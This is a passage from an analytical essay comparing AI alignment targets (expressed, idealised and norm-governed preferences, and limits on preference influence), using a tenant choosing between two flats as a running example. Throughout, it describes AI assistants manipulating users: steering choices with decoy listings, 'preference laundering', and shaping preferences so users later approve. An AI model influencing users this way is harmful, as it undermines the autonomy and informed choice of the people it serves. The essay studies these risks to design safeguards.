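Counting only the original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

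Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards objectionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out every plan except doing nothing.

The tenant's choice between two flats can be used to test any alignment target. On Monday an assistant lists the 20-minute flat at 1,400, the 45-minute flat at 1,000, and a decoy that is worse than the 20-minute flat on both time and price, at 25 minutes and 1,450. The tenant picks the 20-minute flat. On Tuesday the decoy is instead worse than the 45-minute flat on both, at 50 minutes and 1,050, and the tenant picks the 45-minute flat. On Wednesday the tenant asks the assistant to book one of the two. The assistant wrote both lists, so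 it could have led the tenant to either flat by its choice of decoy.

### Expressed preferences, with their context

The most direct target is what people say and choose, as long as the system also accounts for the circumstances. The standard formula for turning an option's value into a probability of choosing it ignores them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this formula satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what else is available. The formula can therefore explain the tenant's switch only as a random slip.

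A model with context effects can fit both choices. In the earlier example, the tenant slightly preferred the 45-minute flat until a decoy raised the value of the 20-minute one. If Tuesday's decoy raises the value of the 45-minute flat in the same way, the tenant clearly prefers that flat. An assistant that subtracted the decoys' effect would book the 45-minute flat.

This approach assumes that people have a settled preference that context effects obscure. Its advantages are that it doesn't replace the person's judgement with someone else's and that researchers can check the model against new choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that models of this kind can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost. They suggest learning a separate model for each value and letting the weights depend on the context, perhaps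 through a mode the user selects. The tenant could switch between saving money and saving time.

But the assistant can subtract the effect of a context only by treating some other context as neutral. Suppose the tenant acts as if a minute is worth 15 when choosing between the two flats that remain without the decoys, but 18 when choosing from all five flats on the original list. At 18, the 20-minute flat wins with a score of −1,760, against −1,810 for the 45-minute one. The longer list is just as natural as the shorter one, and if the tenant has no rate independent of the list, there is no undisturbed preference for the assistant to recover.

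The assistant could instead respect each answer in its own context, but then whoever writes the list of options largely decides the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a system may have an incentive to manipulate the context. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slower version, "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of the user's preferences over many interactions, so the system appears to serve wishes it helped to create. The e-book experiment, where an assistant's descriptions strongly influenced which book people picked, suggests this could happen even in one conversation.

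Answers also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference training fixes the target when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. Yet newer answers don't always deserve more weight. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her two requests don't determine which one the assistant should follow, because she may have changed her mind or may be having the lapse she wanted help with.

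The assistant could avoid part of the problem by giving up control of the context. It could draw the tenant's shortlists at random and book the flat that the tenant picks more often. A landlord's commission then couldn't influence the lists, although the stock of available flats still could. If the tenant picked the 20-minute flat from 55 per cent of the lists, the assistant would have a fair way to decide, but it still wouldn't know whether the tenant had preferred that flat all along.

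### Synthesised and idealised preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he describes the rest as "accessible but not accessed". A short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, can make a person imagine two situations and judge one better. Each judgement has a direction and a strength, though the strength is harder to define.

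Armstrong wants an AI to estimate how a person would react to a vast number of such prompts, most of which the person would never receive. Each prompt should be short and the first of its kind in perhaps a week. These limits are meant to capture the person's initial reaction and give the AI little power to change it. According to the Future of Life Institute, which summarises his wider research agenda, the AI would then combine these "partial preferences" into a utility function covering everything the person cares about. His term refers to the separate small judgements, not to the partial reading.

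Armstrong expects the judgements to conflict, because different wordings can bring different considerations to mind. He also wants to include questions people have never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose. Armstrong replied that they do "a bit of both", and that the pattern of contradictions is informative.

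The reader also worried that someone might answer at random and later defend the answer, much as students in an experiment by Ariely and colleagues stayed consistent with an arbitrary first price. Armstrong replied that the AI wouldn't actually ask anyone all these questions. This prevents a first answer from influencing later ones, but each predicted answer would still depend on how its question was worded.

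The assistant would therefore need a rule for combining the tenant's predicted answers. Suppose it considers 100 questions about the two flats. The tenant would choose the 20-minute flat in 80 per cent of the questions that mention the commute first and in 30 per cent of those that mention the rent first. With 50 questions of each kind, the 20-minute flat wins by 55 to 45, but if 30 mention the commute first and 70 mention the rent first, it loses by 45 to 55. The assistant could ask the tenant which kind of question to trust, but the wording of that question could also affect the answer.

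A more ambitious approach is to predict what the person would want if they were better informed. The best-known version is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Juggins (2025) explains in *How to specify an alignment target* that, under this approach, an AI would do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, could think as fast as it does, and knew themselves perfectly. Armstrong describes his questions about unfamiliar issues as a first tentative step in this direction.

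Idealisation works well if people have preferences but lack facts. The tenant may have chosen the 20-minute flat on Monday because Monday's list made 1,400 look like a normal rent. If seeing a table of local rents would change that choice, the assistant can act on the better-informed choice. This fits the discovered reading, because the AI predicts what the tenant would otherwise have to learn from experience.

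The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been inclined to accept a view of this kind, but one of his doubts in *On the limits of idealized values* is that idealisation may not have a single result. Suppose the assistant simulates two years of the tenant's life. In one simulation, the tenant spends a year in the 20-minute flat, comes to love the free evenings, moves to the 45-minute flat and ends up valuing a minute at 22. In another, the tenant starts in the 45-minute flat, learns to enjoy reading on the train, then tries the 20-minute flat and ends up valuing a minute at 9. Both have lived in both flats, but the first would book the nearer flat and the second the farther one. If the assistant chooses between them by asking which one an ideal tenant would trust, it must already know who the ideal tenant is.

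Carlsmith also worries that this view makes people too passive, because at some point they have to decide who to be instead of trying to match the self they would become. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, idealised values can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for. Derek's case shows that even an assistant that knew the right preferences could serve them by turning him into someone who no longer had them.

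Carlsmith still thinks that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give a hypothetical self. So the assistant could treat its simulations as advice. If nearly every route led to the 20-minute flat, it would have good reason to book it. If the routes led to different flats, it could tell the tenant that the answer seems to depend on whether they would come to enjoy the train, and let them decide.

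### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, because people construct them from their reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then puts the values on a common scale where possible, and finally decides. For the tenant, the first stage is easy, since one flat is nearer and the other cheaper. The second stage can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function would rank both options on one scale even if the person had no common scale for them.

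One proposal is that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Under this proposal, the AI should not assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the user make an informed decision rather than pretend to know which option is better. It should let people's values change without manipulating them, and should consider the interests of others. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but those preferences don't determine how it should help.

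Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or faithful to the instructions, rather than say what they want for themselves. The researchers call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. On this view, ratings are evidence about a standard, and developers misdescribe their methods when they say they align a model with people's preferences.

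On Wednesday, an assistant that followed these norms would tell the tenant that their choice had changed when the list did. It would explain that the 20-minute flat costs an extra 16 a month for each minute saved, and show the two flats again without a decoy. It can do this whether the tenant has a settled rate, a range or none. But the tenant may have asked the assistant to book a flat because they were tired of choosing, and both flats may be gone by evening. A good human assistant would probably ask once more and then pick one with the tenant's permission, so the norms need to cover that case.

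Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by an AI to help negotiate its norms. Most users might say, for example, that they would enjoy an AI that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Counting their preferences would favour building it, but a negotiated norm might give copyright holders a veto. Because full negotiation is slow, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use quicker methods to approximate what fair deliberation would produce.

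*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that when the parties negotiating a norm hold harmful values, the procedure may simply endorse those values, and argues for a minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation. For instance, landlords and letting agents might agree that assistants may hide flats from people on benefits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a fair agreement must be justifiable to everyone it affects, including the people who never see those flats. This requirement protects those people only if they have a say in the agreement, and somebody would also have to write the minimum standard.

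The parties may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on principles more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and that each group can have its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This saves time but brings back Carlsmith's problem, because designers can imagine the negotiation in many ways, and a different starting position or order of business may produce a different agreement.

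### Limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do it. They borrow their framework from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. At time t, the model contains the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs b. Two things act on them, the AI's action a and the structure of the interaction m, which includes how the AI presents options and asks questions. Together they determine the probabilities of the next state:

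(x, θ, b at time t + 1) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

Booking or recommending a flat for the tenant is part of *a*, and putting a decoy on the list is part of *m*. Asking the tenant what a minute is worth is also part of *m*, so in this model eliciting a preference can change it. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, such as being home early tonight; practical goals, such as saving for a deposit; commitments that form part of a person's identity, such as being a parent who is there at dinner; and abstract values.

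The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits.

| Limit | Requirement | Example for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a set level | Don't use one tiring journey to undo a savings plan |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't strongly regret the outcome when looking back | The tenant is still content with the choice after a year |
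| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to those that would have formed under a baseline | Don't use decoys to change what a minute is worth |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | Don't leave the tenant with a worse idea of normal rents |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the AI knows about what the person wants, the more it keeps options open | Look for a lease that the tenant can end early |

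To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare two averages:

influence at time t = distance between average θ with the AI and average θ under the baseline

They cap both the influence at any one time and its total over the whole period. Suppose the tenant would keep valuing a minute at 15 under the baseline, but with the assistant the value rises from 15 to 16, 18 and then 21 over successive weeks. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 6, for a total of 10. A total limit of 8 would rule this out, and so would a cap of 5 at any one time.

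But comparing averages can hide a lot of influence. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to push the tenant's value for a minute up to 25 or down to 5. The average is still 15, so the formula gives an influence of zero, even though the direction of the push determines where the tenant lives. The same would happen if a shop promoted products at random, as the researchers did with e-books. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would reveal the influence.

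Reflective endorsement also has a weakness. It relies on the person's final preferences, as the bottom row of Bob's table does, and Bob the conspiracy theorist is content. The limit on influence therefore has to prevent the AI from creating preferences that will later lead the person to approve of its conduct.

Like the role norms, these limits can apply even if the tenant has no correct rate for the assistant to find. They wouldn't determine which flat the assistant should book, but they would rule out the decoys and give it a reason to look for a short lease. They are also less restrictive than the most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues consider. Kanwal and Tran object that, under that objective, the best action would often be to do nothing, and they regard some influence on preferences as natural.

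The main difficulty is choosing the baseline, because the tenant has to see some list of flats. If the baseline is an ordinary property website full of decoys, the assistant may be free to use similar ones. If it is a random sample of flats, the assistant may have to undo the influence of every website the tenant has already visited. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that an educational AI might need to be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that comparing an AI's influence with no intervention isn't enough when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since intervening may then restore a person's agency.

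The framework also leaves open the size of the limits and the measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran reply that any system involves such choices, and that their framework at least exposes those choices to criticism. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a route planner would need weaker guarantees than a companion that someone talks to every day for years.

The AI can't observe the preferences it is supposed to protect, but researchers could still measure its influence by comparing people's choices. They could randomly assign tenants to the assistant or the baseline for a month, then show everyone the same five flats. If the two groups chose differently, the assistant would have influenced them. The test works whether or not anyone had a settled rate at the start. However, it only detects influence that differs between the groups and lasts until the final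 choice.

### Do the people who set the rules have settled answers?

Role norms and limits on influence both shift the question from users to the people who write the rules, who also have to answer questions. Juggins argues that the real power lies in the process that sets the target. In his account, developers first choose a broad idea, then write a detailed specification, and then turn that into something they can use for training. In an early project, the AI company Anthropic went almost directly from the idea of a helpful and harmless assistant to ratings by crowd workers. It later wrote a constitution, a list of principles for its models. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and commented on proposed rules.

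There is some reason to trust people's stated principles more than their individual choices. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that humans are fairly good at defining rational axioms but bad at following them, and favours aligning AI with stated axioms over observed behaviour. The tenant might well agree that a flat nobody should want ought not to affect a choice between two others, even though one has just affected the tenant's own choice. In the early experiments on bets, most of the men who contradicted themselves changed an answer when the experimenter pressed them.

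But an axiom of this kind only requires people to be consistent, while the norms for an assistant often conflict. Nearly everyone may agree that an assistant should respect users' autonomy and save them time, but they may disagree about whether it should drop the 60-minute flat from the list without asking, which trades one norm against the other. A panel might also be stricter if asked whether assistants may "hide" unsuitable flats than if asked whether they may "filter out" such flats. The PluriHarms ratings showed that wording can shift judgements of harm too.

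Numerical limits probably depend even more on which options people are shown. Few people could say how far an assistant should be allowed to shift the value that users put on a minute. A panel offered limits of 1, 5 and 10 per cent might choose 5, while another panel offered 5, 10 and 20 per cent might choose 10. This would be another case of the compromise effect, and the chosen limit would apply to every user of the system. People may have much firmer views about simpler rules, such as one against inventing facts about a product.

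Developers also have to turn the rules into training data. One method Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to train assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance. Those judgements may depend on whether people see one response or two, as other ratings do, so context can affect what the model learns even when the norm is well drafted.

Still, the people who set rules have advantages over someone choosing a flat, because they can take months, hear objections, publish their reasons and revise their decisions. The AI researcher Jan Leike has proposed assemblies of randomly selected members of the public, who would learn about a question with help from AI and discuss it before deciding. Developers would train a language model on recordings of these discussions and use it to simulate assemblies on new questions. But if the organisers always presented the options in the same order, the model could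 learn the effect of that order and repeat it in every simulation.

Organisers could test whether an assembly's conclusions depend on the wording and proposals it is given by running several assemblies on the same question and varying both. If all of them ruled out undisclosed promotion, developers could treat that norm as settled. If the amount of influence they permitted varied with the proposals, the assemblies would have established only a range. An accountable body would then have to choose a figure within that range, explain the choice and review it later.

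Rules that are partly arbitrary should be easy to change. This favours what Juggins calls a fully dynamic target, where humans keep control and can revise it at any time. But an AI used by millions of people may influence the public from which the next assembly is drawn. Bob's problem then applies to a whole society, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to a group's changing preferences. A developer could test for this influence by releasing a new assistant in some randomly chosen regions first, then holding assemblies there and elsewhere before completing the release. If the regions with the assistant wanted looser rules for it, the organisers would have to find out whether people there had learned that it was safe or had been won over by it.
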